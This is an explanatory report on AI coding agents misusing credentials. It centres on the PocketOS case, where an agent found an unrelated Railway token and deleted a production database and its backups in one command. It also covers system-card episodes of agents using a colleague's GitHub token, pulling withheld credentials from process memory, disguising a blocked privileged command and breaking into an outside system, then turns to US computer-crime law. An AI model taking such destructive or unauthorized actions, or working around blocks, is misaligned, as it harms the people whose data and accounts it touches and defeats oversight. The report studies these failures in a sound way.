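PocketOS was using the agent built into Cursor, Anysphere's code editor. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane expected someone to tell him he should have used a better model, so he stresses that he was paying for the most expensive tier.

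The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into what Crane calls a credential mismatch. He doesn't explain the term, but it usually means that a program is using a different password or key from the one the service expects, for instance because somebody changed it in only one place. An engineer would compare the two settings or ask a colleague. The agent instead decided to delete a volume, which is a virtual disk that Railway attaches to a service such as a database. The Daily WTF's commentary *Empty Pockets* describes the plan as deleting and recreating the volume. If so, the agent chose the same kind of repair that Kiro had reportedly chosen for Cost Explorer.

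To delete the volume, the agent needed a token for Railway's API, the interface that lets other programs control the service. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. The podcast episode *Claude deletes a company but it's not really Claude's fault*, by two backup specialists, says the credentials were in a plain-text YAML file, a common format for settings, but Crane's post doesn't specify the type of file.

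The agent then ran a single command, which sent Railway the token, the ID of a volume and the instruction "volumeDelete". Railway's system deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. It took nine seconds, by Crane's count.

Abdelwahab reprints the same command and confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and used it on a production volume. The central facts are therefore better supported than in the Replit case, where the command is known only from the agent's own message.

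It is less clear why an attempt to repair staging destroyed production. The only direct explanation comes from the agent, which wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's ID. They could well have shared it. Railway's developer guide, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, uses "volume instance" to mean a volume in one particular environment, which suggests that one volume can have several instances. The agent's command named a volume, not an instance. But neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says that this is what happened or explains where the agent got the ID.

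### What only the agent vouches for

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database and published its answer as a written confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* advised readers to be skeptical of the details because the chatbot had supplied some of them. The doubts about the Replit agent's apology also apply to this confession.

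The explanation the agent wrote afterwards is the only source for what it believed about the volume and for its admission that it never read Railway's documentation. As far as the public can tell, it is also the only source for the agent's reason for the deletion. Crane says in his own words that the agent wanted to fix the mismatch, and he may have seen this in the session record, but he published only the command and the explanation.

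The agent also wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, and this became the most repeated part of the story. The one safety rule it quoted at length forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git is the program that keeps the history of a project's code. Deleting a disk at a hosting company is not a git command, so the rule's wording doesn't cover the deletion, although its purpose clearly does. Crane says the language matches Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. He did not publish the project rules, so outsiders can't check whether any of them mentioned databases, production or looking for tokens.

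One statement in the agent's explanation, "you never asked me to delete anything", doesn't depend on the agent's self-knowledge, because Crane could confirm it himself. Lemkin had told his agent to leave everything alone, whereas the deletion at PocketOS was just outside the assigned task.

### The date, the outage and the missing three months

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, though some reports give the 25th. Crane wrote on Saturday that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and he described 23 April as the day before the incident. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives the 24th. Crane published his post on the 25th, according to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026), a report for the French technology site Numerama.

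The often-repeated "30-hour outage" is less well supported. It appears in the AI-generated summary of OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), but Crane wrote that he had waited thirty hours for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS had restored an older backup and its customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. Crane doesn't say how long the service was down.

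The newest separate backup was three months old, so every reservation and new customer since January was missing. When people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS's newest subscribers had also disappeared from its database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them.

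Railway then recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a post by Crane, dated 27 April, saying that Railway's chief executive had just told him of the recovery. The site describes the data as restored "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab also says that the customer has everything back. Reports from the first days, such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, describe the company as still relying on its old backup.

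Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used. He says customers can schedule backups of a volume, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, whether or not the customer has asked for any. He adds that the agent's call set off further deletions that made the backups "look unavailable" in the customer's dashboard. That wording suggests that some copies survived the call. Crane was right that he could no longer reach his recent backups, but they were not all gone. AWS had likewise found a copy of Grigorev's database that he couldn't see. Both customers got their data back only because the host had kept a copy and its staff looked for it.

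### A token for web addresses

Crane had created the token to add and remove PocketOS's custom domains through Railway's command-line tool. According to Crane, nothing warned him when he created it that it could perform every operation in Railway's API, including deleting volumes. He says PocketOS would never have stored it had he known.

He goes further and calls every Railway token "effectively root", after the all-powerful administrator account on many computers. This is wrong. Abdelwahab lists four ways to get access to the API, and Railway's *Public API* page still listed the same four in late November 2026:

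| Type | What it opens | What Railway recommends it for |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can reach, in all workspaces | Personal scripts, local development |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | A team's shared automation |
| Project token | One environment of one project | Deployments |
| OAuth | Whatever the user approves on a consent screen | Other companies' applications |

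Crane's token was an account token, the broadest of the four types. A project token for staging could not have accessed production. But Crane is right about the lack of limits on operations. The first three types restrict where a token works, not what it can do there, so he could not have made one that could manage domains but not delete anything. Even a project token for production might have been enough to delete the volume.

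Railway largely concedes the point about the creation screen. Abdelwahab writes that a narrower token was available but that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick", so the easiest choice gave the token far more power than its job required. According to Railway's documentation, a user creates an account token by picking "No workspace" from a menu. Someone in a hurry could easily mistake that for the most limited option, but it gives the token access to all the user's workspaces. It isn't known whether Crane saw the menu in this form.

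The recommendation in the table's first row is itself a problem, because Railway suggests its most powerful token, the account token, for local development, and coding agents usually run on the machine used for that work. Railway tells users not to share an account token with anyone. A developer can follow that rule and still save the token in a project folder, where any agent working in the folder can read it.

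### A valid request that nobody had authorized

Railway's first defence is that the request was authenticated. Abdelwahab writes that the API ran it exactly as it would have run a command from an engineer or from a CI pipeline, an automated process that tests and publishes code. He sums up the rule as "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs", where a mutation is any request that changes something. Thousands of customers have written programs that rely on this rule.

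This accurately describes what Railway's computers did. They verified that the token was genuine and belonged to Crane's account. In a sense, they also checked authorization. An account token allows everything its owner may do, and Crane was allowed to delete his own volumes, so the request passed.

But Railway's records show only what Crane was allowed to do, and it is hard to find anyone who decided on this deletion. Crane made the token to manage domains, and whoever saved it in the file presumably wanted it there for the same purpose. Whoever started the agent asked for some work in staging. Railway's engineers had decided that an account token should give access to everything, but that decision was about tokens in general, not PocketOS's bookings. Only the agent chose to delete anything, and it had no authority over PocketOS's data.

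A bank is in a similar position when someone withdraws money with a stolen card and the correct PIN. The bank has checked what it can, but the cardholder never agreed to the withdrawal.

The deletion was plainly unauthorized under Saltzer and Schroeder's test, which depends on what the owner wanted. Nobody at PocketOS is known to have agreed to any deletion, in staging or elsewhere. This makes it a clearer example than the two deletions of the previous winter, in which somebody had let the agent go ahead.

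PocketOS created a token that could do anything and left it where an agent could read it, but this doesn't show that it consented to the call. People don't agree to every possible use of a key by being careless with it. Railway still shouldn't be blamed for accepting the request, because a hosting company can't be expected to guess what its customer intended, and no host could safely automate anything if customers could disown valid requests afterwards. It is harder to say how the CFAA would apply, since liability may depend more on what the token gave access to than on why Crane had it made.

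### Crane, Railway, Cursor and the critics

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and a good part of the internet blamed Crane.

He complains that Cursor advertised protection it did not deliver. He quotes its documentation on "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands which might damage a production environment, and its advice that a human should approve privileged operations. He also lists earlier failures. In December 2025, by his account, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order but kept running commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to enforce such limits.

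Crane sensibly concludes that limits which must hold belong in the API and the token system, not in a prompt. But he doesn't say in his post whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands, a detail needed to judge Cursor's role. If it was, someone at PocketOS approved the request to Railway. If it wasn't, it matters whether PocketOS had turned off the approval step or Cursor's settings let the command through anyway. Cursor could presumably clarify this, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery. Crane left Anthropic's share of the responsibility for a later post.

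He considers Railway's failures arguably worse than Cursor's because they affected every customer with live data on the platform. One call could delete a production volume without confirmation or delay, and deleting the volume also deleted its backups. On 23 April, the day before the deletion, Railway had also been promoting a new server that lets coding agents operate its platform. The agent at PocketOS didn't use that server. The Verge refers to "Railway's API for AI agents", but the address in the published command belongs to the general API.

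Within ten minutes of the deletion, Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who replied, "Oh my. That 1000% shouldn't be possible." But a copy of Railway's own guide to volumes from 14 April, ten days earlier, warns that the delete operation permanently removes a volume and all its data. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told that customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions made in the dashboard. Railway's *Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025) had announced that period the previous August, describing it as help for customers who move too fast or select the wrong environment. Railway had left deletion through the API unchanged.

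Crane's critics point first to where he kept the token. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread started by sungkhum, one user wrote that anyone who didn't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did" had little to worry about. The next remark in the thread was that scoped keys would still be nice. Baba Aissa took his headline from a comment that the whole thing was "this guy's" fault. *Gone in 9 seconds*, in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, also reports criticism of Crane on social media.

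Crane describes setting the agent to work in staging and leaving a production credential within its reach. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss in part to a decision to give the agent access to production, but leaving the credential there was an oversight.

The criticism about backups is harder for Crane to answer. Railway's *Backups* page states, in a list of caveats, that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Crane quotes the sentence himself and calls it buried, but it was published, and other customers had understood it. Months before the incident, tlonny had asked Railway about this in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, for fear of wiping production by accident one day. An engineer could have caused the same loss by mistake with no agent involved, and a company whose customers can't work without its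 database should not have had to fall back on a copy from January.

Still, the token did no harm until an agent went looking for a way around an obstacle, and only then did the careless storage and Railway's missing delay lead to disaster. *Claude deletes a company but it's not really Claude's fault* blames Claude for violating its instructions, and the people who set up the credentials and backups for the fact that it could reach the data at all. That seems about right, though Railway shares the blame for the access. PocketOS and Railway largely determined the size of the loss, but the agent decided to search for a token and use it. The two companies that could do the most about that behavior had made no statement.

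Railway distinguished agents from human users, whereas Amazon had argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool. Abdelwahab writes that a person who runs a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. A person also understands the difference between production and staging "even when the API treats them the same". He concludes that the assumptions behind Railway's API no longer fit many of the people and programs that use it.

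### What Railway changed, and what it left

Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour recovery period to volumes deleted through the API. The company announced the change on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), saying that one command shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database. It also delayed the deletion of backups, so a customer in Crane's position should now be able to restore everything without waiting for staff to find a copy.

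Crane had instead asked for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete on its own, such as a text message to the owner. A prompt to type "DELETE" would not be enough, because an agent could do that too. For a hosting company, the delay has an advantage over either kind of confirmation because automated processes that legitimately delete volumes keep working. But it helps only if somebody notices the deletion within two days. Crane noticed within minutes, but a company that loses a rarely used archive might not notice in time.

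Deleting a volume also differs from wiping it, which empties the disk but leaves it in place. In May, a customer who had accidentally replaced the volume holding a production database asked for help in muckenhammer-create's *Production Data Loss* (2026). The customer was told that a deleted volume can be restored for 48 hours, but a wiped one cannot. By August, Railway had added plainer advice for users of Postgres, a widely used database program, that volume backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against the loss of the volume, which requires a separate export of the database. In December 2026, Railway's documentation still included the warning that wiping a volume destroys its backups.

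The tokens have changed least. Abdelwahab promised to review how tokens are created so that users could see how much access each one gives. Seven months later, Railway's documentation described the same token types, and "No workspace" still produced the broadest one. The documentation listed no way to limit an account, workspace or project token to particular operations. Railway has become more explicit about the danger in places, such as its *Access groups* page from August, which tells customers to treat a workspace token like administrator access and to share it only with people they would make administrators.

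For agents, Railway recommends the server it was promoting the day before the deletion. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach. The agent gets short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, so no token needs to be stored in a file. Abdelwahab writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent connected this way can still read the developer's files, and if one of them contains an old account token, that token will work as well as it did in April.

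## Anthropic's and OpenAI's own reports of agents using other people's credentials

About eleven weeks before the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind PocketOS's agent, had used tokens that nobody had given it. The report appears in the model's *System Card* (2026). AI companies publish a system card with a major new model to describe what it can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Anthropic also included episodes from its own workplace, where staff had used unfinished versions of Opus 4.6 for ordinary engineering before its release in February.

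### A colleague's GitHub token

Anthropic asked its staff several times to report worrying or surprising behaviour and collected hundreds of observations. Two of the episodes it published concern tokens.

In one case, an employee asked the agent to open a pull request on GitHub, a website where companies keep their code. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before accepting it. The agent couldn't open one because it was not logged in to GitHub. It searched for a way in and found a personal access token that had been misplaced on an internal system. Such a token works in place of a GitHub password. The agent used it, although Anthropic says the model was aware that the token belonged to a different user.

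Ana's agent did something similar with the token in Ben's backup script, though Ben had at least put his token there for a program to use. GitHub normally shows a pull request under the name of the token's owner, so the colleague would have appeared to propose a change they had never seen. Many teams also require someone other than the author to approve a change. If an agent files a change under a colleague's name, the employee who asked for it can get around that rule by approving it themselves. Anthropic doesn't say that this happened.

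The agent could have first sent the employee a single message explaining that the change was ready but it wasn't logged in to GitHub, and asking them to log in or open the pull request themselves. Logging in usually takes about a minute, and the pull request would then have been under the right name.

The Slack episode is less clear-cut. The agent needed information from Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool to search it. On the computer where it was running, it found a token for Slack, the workplace chat service. It used the token to ask a bot that answers questions about the knowledge base, posting in a public channel from its user's own account.

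The token gave access to the account of the agent's own user, not another person's, and Anthropic says the agent had intentionally broad permissions on that machine. But someone who lets an agent read their files hasn't necessarily agreed to let it post under their name where colleagues can see it, and a question to a company bot can reveal what they are working on. The agent should have told the user what it needed to look up, shown them the message and asked whether it could post it from their account. The user might well have agreed, or might have asked the bot privately and pasted in the answer.

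Anthropic lists other reckless shortcuts alongside the tokens. In one, the agent used an internal tool for something the tool clearly didn't support. To do so, it had to set an environment variable whose name included "DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED". Like Lemkin's freeze, this warning was only text, and the threat of firing, which probably deters employees, doesn't apply to an agent.

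Anthropic had an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, check about 10% of the actions that Opus 4.6 took for staff in Claude Code, to look for unreported cases. The check found further "occasional" cases of the agent aggressively taking tokens, and some where it used overly broad permissions after narrower ones failed. Anthropic gave no count. It said better prompting could fix part of the problem in coding work and that it had changed Claude Code accordingly. Those changes wouldn't have reached PocketOS, whose agent ran inside Cursor.

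### Credentials that Anthropic had withheld

Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that early versions of the model searched for credentials in a number of instances. In several cases, they inspected the memory of running programs to obtain credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them. These included credentials for messaging services, source code repositories and Anthropic's own API. Occasionally, the model did such things just after Claude Code or a similar program had warned it not to work around an obstacle.

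When the company has withheld a credential and the software has issued an instruction to stop, one cannot argue that nobody had forbidden the agent to use it, as one at least could if the agent had found a token in a readable file.

In another episode, Claude Code's automated check blocked a command that would have run with elevated privileges. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to do the same thing in a disguised form, but a further check stopped the attempt.

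Anthropic counted "a few dozen significant incidents" of all kinds in its internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all of them with earlier versions. It considers the final version greatly improved, though not completely free of unwanted actions. It says that even the early versions were less prone to such actions than Opus 4.6. It compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous mountains. The comparison fits credentials fairly well, because a model that oversteps less often can still cause worse incidents if it can reach secrets that a weaker model could not, and if people let it work alone for longer because it is usually reliable.

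Anthropic also admits that it didn't know how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff. Its automated tests struggle to imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the trouble occurred. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour safety review before wider internal use, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, while employees were using the model and Anthropic was monitoring it.

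### Guessed passwords

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, reports that an early version of the model tried to guess a computer's root password. On another occasion, an early version changed a setting so that a testing program would run the model's own command with root privileges.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a similar case. During an evaluation, an unfinished version of the model accidentally lost its login to a service. It tried common passwords and eventually found another way in that somebody had left open. This is milder than it sounds, because the model had been using the service legitimately a moment earlier and was trying to get back in. But an agent that finds a password in a file might think it was meant to use it, and a guessed password leaves no room for that mistake. An employee who lost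 a login would be expected to ask for a new one.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a long-running model in limited internal use handled an authentication token in a way OpenAI had designed its safeguards to stop.

### What the published rates count

Anthropic has no obvious reason to invent episodes that embarrass it, so the accounts are good evidence that agents do these things. They are much weaker evidence of how often. The figures in the four system cards look precise, but none of them is a rate for taking credentials:

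| Model | Published figure | What it counts | Where Anthropic observed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | No rate; the check covered about 10% of actions | Concerning actions of all kinds | Internal use of Claude Code |
| Mythos Preview, mostly earlier versions | A few dozen incidents | Significant incidents of all kinds | Internal use |
| Mythos Preview, earlier versions | Under 0.001% of interactions | Breaking a rule and then trying to hide it | Internal testing |
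| Opus 4.8 | Under 0.01% of completions | Attempts to get around a block on certain websites | Evaluations, within monitored internal traffic |
| Opus 5, including earlier versions | Under 0.01% of completions | Attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions | Internal traffic, including some evaluations |

Anthropic adds that attempts by Opus 5 to get into a service illegitimately were even rarer. It doesn't publish how many completions it monitored for either Opus model, so outsiders can't convert the percentages into a number of cases.

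Measuring the rate per completion also makes the behaviour look rarer than it would to a user. A completion is normally a single response from the model, and an agent can need hundreds of them for one request. Suppose a task takes 200 completions and one completion in 10,000 contains such an attempt. If the attempts were spread evenly, about one task in fifty would include one. That is an upper limit, because the reported rate is below 0.01% and several attempts probably fall within the same task. Still, a rate "under 0.01%" could be high enough for a busy engineering team to notice the behaviour.

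However, most of those completions gave the model no reason to look for a credential. Qu and colleagues got much higher numbers in scenarios they built to give the model such a reason. Deployers would most like to know how often an agent in real use takes a credential it wasn't given when it lacks the access it needs and one is within reach, but nobody has published that figure.

The trend is also unclear. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 got around restrictions less often than Mythos Preview and the previous Opus model, except for limits on network requests, where it was similar. Its worst cases were also less concerning than those of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's staff had used it less before release, so there were fewer chances for something bad to happen. Opus 5 then did about as badly as its sister model Mythos 5. These comparisons cover restrictions in general, and each is made against different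 models. The behaviour may well have become less common since Opus 4.6, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

Anthropic relies heavily on Claude models to find suspicious behaviour by other Claude models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that agreement between models of one family may reflect shared assumptions. If one Claude model treats borrowing a colleague's login to finish a job as acceptable, another reading the transcript may do the same and not flag it. The critique argues that the system card states some conclusions with more confidence than the methods justify, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

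Before publishing the Opus 5 card, Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the safety findings with the company's internal discussions. The review found no misrepresentation in what it covered, but criticized the draft as understating how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later withdrew them. Anthropic published the criticism and says it revised the text. This is more openness than most companies offer about their products' faults, but the reviewer was again a Claude model and Anthropic decided what to publish.

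Anthropic's employees aren't typical users either. They are skilled engineers working on computers full of internal tools, and they often used unfinished versions of the models. A small company might have fewer secrets that an agent could reach, or it might, like PocketOS, have a token with full permissions in an unrelated file and nobody monitoring the agent.

### Tests with planted temptations

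Constructed tests avoid some of these problems because the researchers know how many chances the model had to misbehave. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic set up computer tasks that couldn't be completed as intended and planted an obvious forbidden shortcut, such as credentials that would get the model past a login page. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to take the worst shortcuts, but it was more likely than earlier models to improvise in other ways, even when its instructions discouraged this. For instance, when it couldn't find an email it was supposed to forward, it sometimes wrote the email itself and sent it.

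Opus 4.6, which took a colleague's token at work, did slightly better than Opus 4.5 on a test that included planted credentials. The planted shortcuts may have been too obvious, whereas a token that someone has really misplaced, found halfway through a dull task, doesn't look like a trap. Anthropic's analysis suggests that Opus 4.6 can often tell a test from real use, even when it doesn't mention this in its reasoning, although the company thinks the effect on its behaviour is modest. The phrase "slightly less likely than Opus 4.5" also doesn't show how often either model took the shortcuts.

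By July the tests were closer to real work. To test Opus 5, Anthropic ran about 3,200 simulated sessions per model, drawn from roughly 1,600 scenarios. Some continued real sessions in which a model had done something destructive or reckless. Opus 5 was much less reckless with its tools, but ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic scores the transcripts on a scale instead of counting violations, and says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

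In one transcript, Opus 5 violated a constraint it had plainly read. It had been reminded that deleting data required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn, and that earlier approvals covered only the action approved. The model noted that the user had asked it to clean up a batch of jobs in the previous turn, decided that was enough authorization, and deleted all 120 jobs. The same reasoning would justify taking a token, since a user who asks for a pull request presumably wants the agent to have whatever it needs to open one.

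### A password on an outside organisation's system

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a more serious case, which occurred during testing. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that in January an early version of Opus 4.6 was taking part in a hacking exercise built by Irregular, a company that Anthropic works with. The exercise was supposed to be isolated from real systems, but it wasn't. The model had disabled its assigned target and repeatedly tried to give up, but a flaw in the setup prevented it from doing so. It then broke into an outside organisation's system, found a password stored there and used it to gain administrator access. With those rights it collected more credentials, changed account settings to make the system easier to reach and read personal information about one individual.

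According to Anthropic, the model believed that all this was part of the exercise. It described the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise in 87% of its recorded reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in only 1%. Afterwards, it also said it had thought its actions were authorized. The recorded reasoning is better evidence than this later statement because the model wrote it during the attack.

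In the GitHub case, the agent knew that the token was someone else's, but it was working inside a company that had given it access and asked it to open a pull request. In this case, the agent had been told to break into systems, was mistaken about whose they were, and did far more with the access. Human security testers normally have a written list of permitted targets and are expected to check it before touching an unfamiliar machine. Anthropic says this incident worries it less than three others it had disclosed in July, largely because the model kept trying to abandon the task, but it is still concerned that the model disregarded the possibility that it was harming real systems.

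When Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 system card in February, it didn't know about the January break-in. A later search of roughly 141,000 cyber evaluation transcripts also missed it, because a separate batch had been left out. Anthropic found that batch in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation it had commissioned to investigate the incidents. Anthropic says METR has wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. That access lets METR check Anthropic's account of the hacking exercises, but not its account of what agents do with tokens in everyday work.

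## Van Buren v. United States: when access is exceeded

An agent that takes a colleague's token or deletes a live database has usually done something its user did not want. Whether a person would break US law by doing the same depends mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986 to deal with hackers.

Courts have had little chance to apply the CFAA to agents. In July 2026, *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the American law firm Alston & Bird, reported no cases on criminal liability for agents that hack on their own. A few days later, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish wrote in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that no court had addressed how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. It is easier to begin with people, so suppose that each agent had been a human contractor who had the same instructions, files and access, and who understood what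 he was typing.

### What the CFAA forbids

The CFAA is section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Its broadest offence, in paragraph (a)(2), is intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorized access, and thereby obtaining information from a protected computer. Practically every computer connected to the internet is protected, so the servers in all these episodes would qualify.

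Congress never defined "without authorization", but paragraph (e)(6) defines "exceeds authorized access" as accessing a computer with authorization and using that access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter".

For a deletion, (a)(2) is an awkward fit. The definition covers altering information, but the offence still requires the person to obtain some, and a contractor who wipes a disk without reading it may have obtained nothing except the server's confirmation. Deletions fit better under the damage offences in paragraph (a)(5):

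- Under (a)(5)(A), it is a crime to knowingly send a program, code or command and thereby intentionally cause damage without authorization. The maximum sentence is ten years.
- Under (a)(5)(B), it is a crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorization and recklessly cause damage as a result. The maximum is five years.
- Under (a)(5)(C), it is a crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorization and cause damage and loss as a result, even by accident. The maximum is one year.

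These maximums are for first offences, and the ten-year and five-year terms apply only if the offence caused further harm, such as a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or systems. A database that nobody can reach over a weekend would seem to qualify, even if the host later restores it. "Loss" includes the cost of investigating and restoring, and revenue lost while the service was down.

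Both (B) and (C) require access without authorization. Congress left out the words "exceeds authorized access", which it used in (a)(2), so someone who has permission to use a computer and exceeds it does not commit either offence, however careless he was. An intruder can be guilty even if he caused the damage by accident, but an employee with a valid login can be charged with causing damage only under (A), and only if he meant to cause it.

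Victims can also sue whoever violated the CFAA, usually if they lost at least $5,000. They have two years to do so and cannot use the CFAA to sue over negligently designed software.

### A licence plate for $5,000

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked an acquaintance, Andrew Albo, for a loan. Albo secretly recorded the request and took the recording to the local sheriff's office. As part of an FBI sting, Albo then offered Van Buren about $5,000 to search the state's law enforcement database, supposedly to find out whether a woman Albo had met was an undercover officer. Van Buren logged in from his patrol car with his own valid credentials and looked up her licence plate. He knew from his training that the department prohibited personal use of the database.

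A jury convicted Van Buren under (a)(2), and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision 6–3 in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

Both sides accepted that Van Buren had permission to use the database and had obtained information from it. They disagreed about whether he was "entitled so to obtain" the record. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, relied heavily on the word "so", which refers back to the one way of obtaining information that the definition has already mentioned, using a computer one is authorized to access. A person therefore exceeds authorized access if he isn't entitled to get the information by using that computer, and his reasons for wanting it are irrelevant. In Barrett's example, an employee may open Folder Y but not Folder X. Taking a file from Folder X is a violation, but taking one from Folder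 Y isn't, even if he does it for a forbidden purpose.

The government argued that "so" covered all the circumstances in which someone obtained information. On its reading, an employee could lawfully open a file in the morning to prepare for a meeting and commit a crime by opening it again in the afternoon to help with a job application to a competitor. Barrett objected that the definition doesn't mention such circumstances, so the government's reading would bring in limits from any private agreement. The government also complained that her reading made "so" superfluous. She answered that without "so", someone who downloaded personnel files that were off limits to him on the computer could argue that he was entitled to the information because the personnel office would have given him a paper copy.

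Barrett also distinguished access "without authorization", by outsiders who have no permission to use the computer, from exceeding authorized access, by insiders who enter a part of it that is closed to them. She treated both forms of the offence as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system, or an area within it. The government's approach would have made an improper purpose matter for insiders but not for outsiders, and she saw no reason for the difference.

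The law's history supported the same conclusion. The 1984 version covered people who used their access for "purposes to which such authorization does not extend", and Congress removed those words two years later. The government's reading was also hard to accept because it would have made it a federal crime to read the news on a work computer against company policy.

### The valet and the joyride

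In a dissent joined by two colleagues, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that Van Buren had obviously exceeded his access because an entitlement always depends on circumstances. A valet, for example, may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride. Similarly, an employee who is entitled to pull the alarm in a fire isn't entitled to pull it to delay a meeting.

He also thought the majority's reading would produce strange results. An employee could delete every file on a computer minutes before resigning without violating the provision, if he was allowed to alter each file in some situation. But an employee who played solitaire would violate it if the employer had prohibited access to the games folder.

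Another of Clarence Thomas's examples resembles the code freeze at Replit. An employee may normally log in to his work laptop while travelling, but his employer tells him not to in a country with untrustworthy networks. He logs in anyway to check his work email. Thomas considered this to be access without authorization, because a gate that is up on most days can be down on others. Whether it is depends on whether an employer can lower a gate just by telling someone to stay out. The majority's rejection of limits based on purpose does not settle this, because the employee's purpose is innocent.

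### Does a rule count as a gate?

In a footnote to the majority opinion, Barrett wrote that the Court "need not address" whether the test depends only on technological limits or also on limits in contracts and policies.

Suppose the ticket company where Ana works keeps its payroll records in a shared folder. Every engineer's login opens the folder, but the staff handbook tells engineers to stay out. If only technical limits count, the gate is up and Ana doesn't violate the CFAA by looking at her colleagues' salaries. If policies count too, the handbook's rule means the gate is down. If the handbook instead lets engineers open the folder only for work, and Ana opens it out of curiosity, she is in Van Buren's position and hasn't exceeded her access on either reading.

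Barrett's reasoning favours the technical reading. She found it implausible that criminal liability should depend on whether an employer phrased its policy as a limit on access or on use. Employers also write the rules about which folders are off limits, and employees forget them, so a locked folder gives clearer warning than a written rule.

On the other hand, "authorization" ordinarily means permission, and people often give or refuse permission in words. If a host tells a guest not to go into the study, leaving the door unlocked doesn't give the guest permission to enter.

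The technical reading also has trouble with passwords. A computer that checks a password lets in anyone who types it correctly, so if getting in were enough, a thief with a stolen password would have authorization. But the CFAA forbids the fraudulent sale of passwords "through which a computer may be accessed without authorization", so Congress must have thought that someone could use a working password and still lack authorization. A sensible technical reading therefore has to consider whom a login is meant to let in, as well as whether it works. The majority also gives some support to the narrower view that a working login is enough. In another footnote, Barrett quotes a scholar who describes authorization as a matter of whether a user's credentials get him past the gate. Van Buren used his own credentials, so the Court had no reason to decide between these two versions.

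### The borrowed login: United States v. Nosal

Two earlier federal appeals court decisions resemble the agent cases more closely, because one involves somebody else's login and the other a deletion by someone with full access.

David Nosal was a director at Korn/Ferry, an executive search firm whose main asset was a database of more than a million executives. He left to set up a competitor, and the firm revoked his access to its computers in December 2004. Two colleagues who joined him lost their access when they left. Nosal's former assistant still worked at Korn/Ferry, and his partners logged in with her credentials three times in 2005. The first time, Nosal had asked for some lists of candidates. One partner thought it would be difficult to explain to the assistant what to look for, so she borrowed the login and ran the search herself.

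A jury convicted Nosal under (a)(4), a related offence that also requires intent to defraud. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the conviction. In *United States v. Nosal*, Judge McKeown (2016) read "without authorization" as a nontechnical term meaning without permission. She wrote, "Unequivocal revocation of computer access closes both the front door and the back door." Korn/Ferry had refused permission, and using an employee's login did not get around that refusal.

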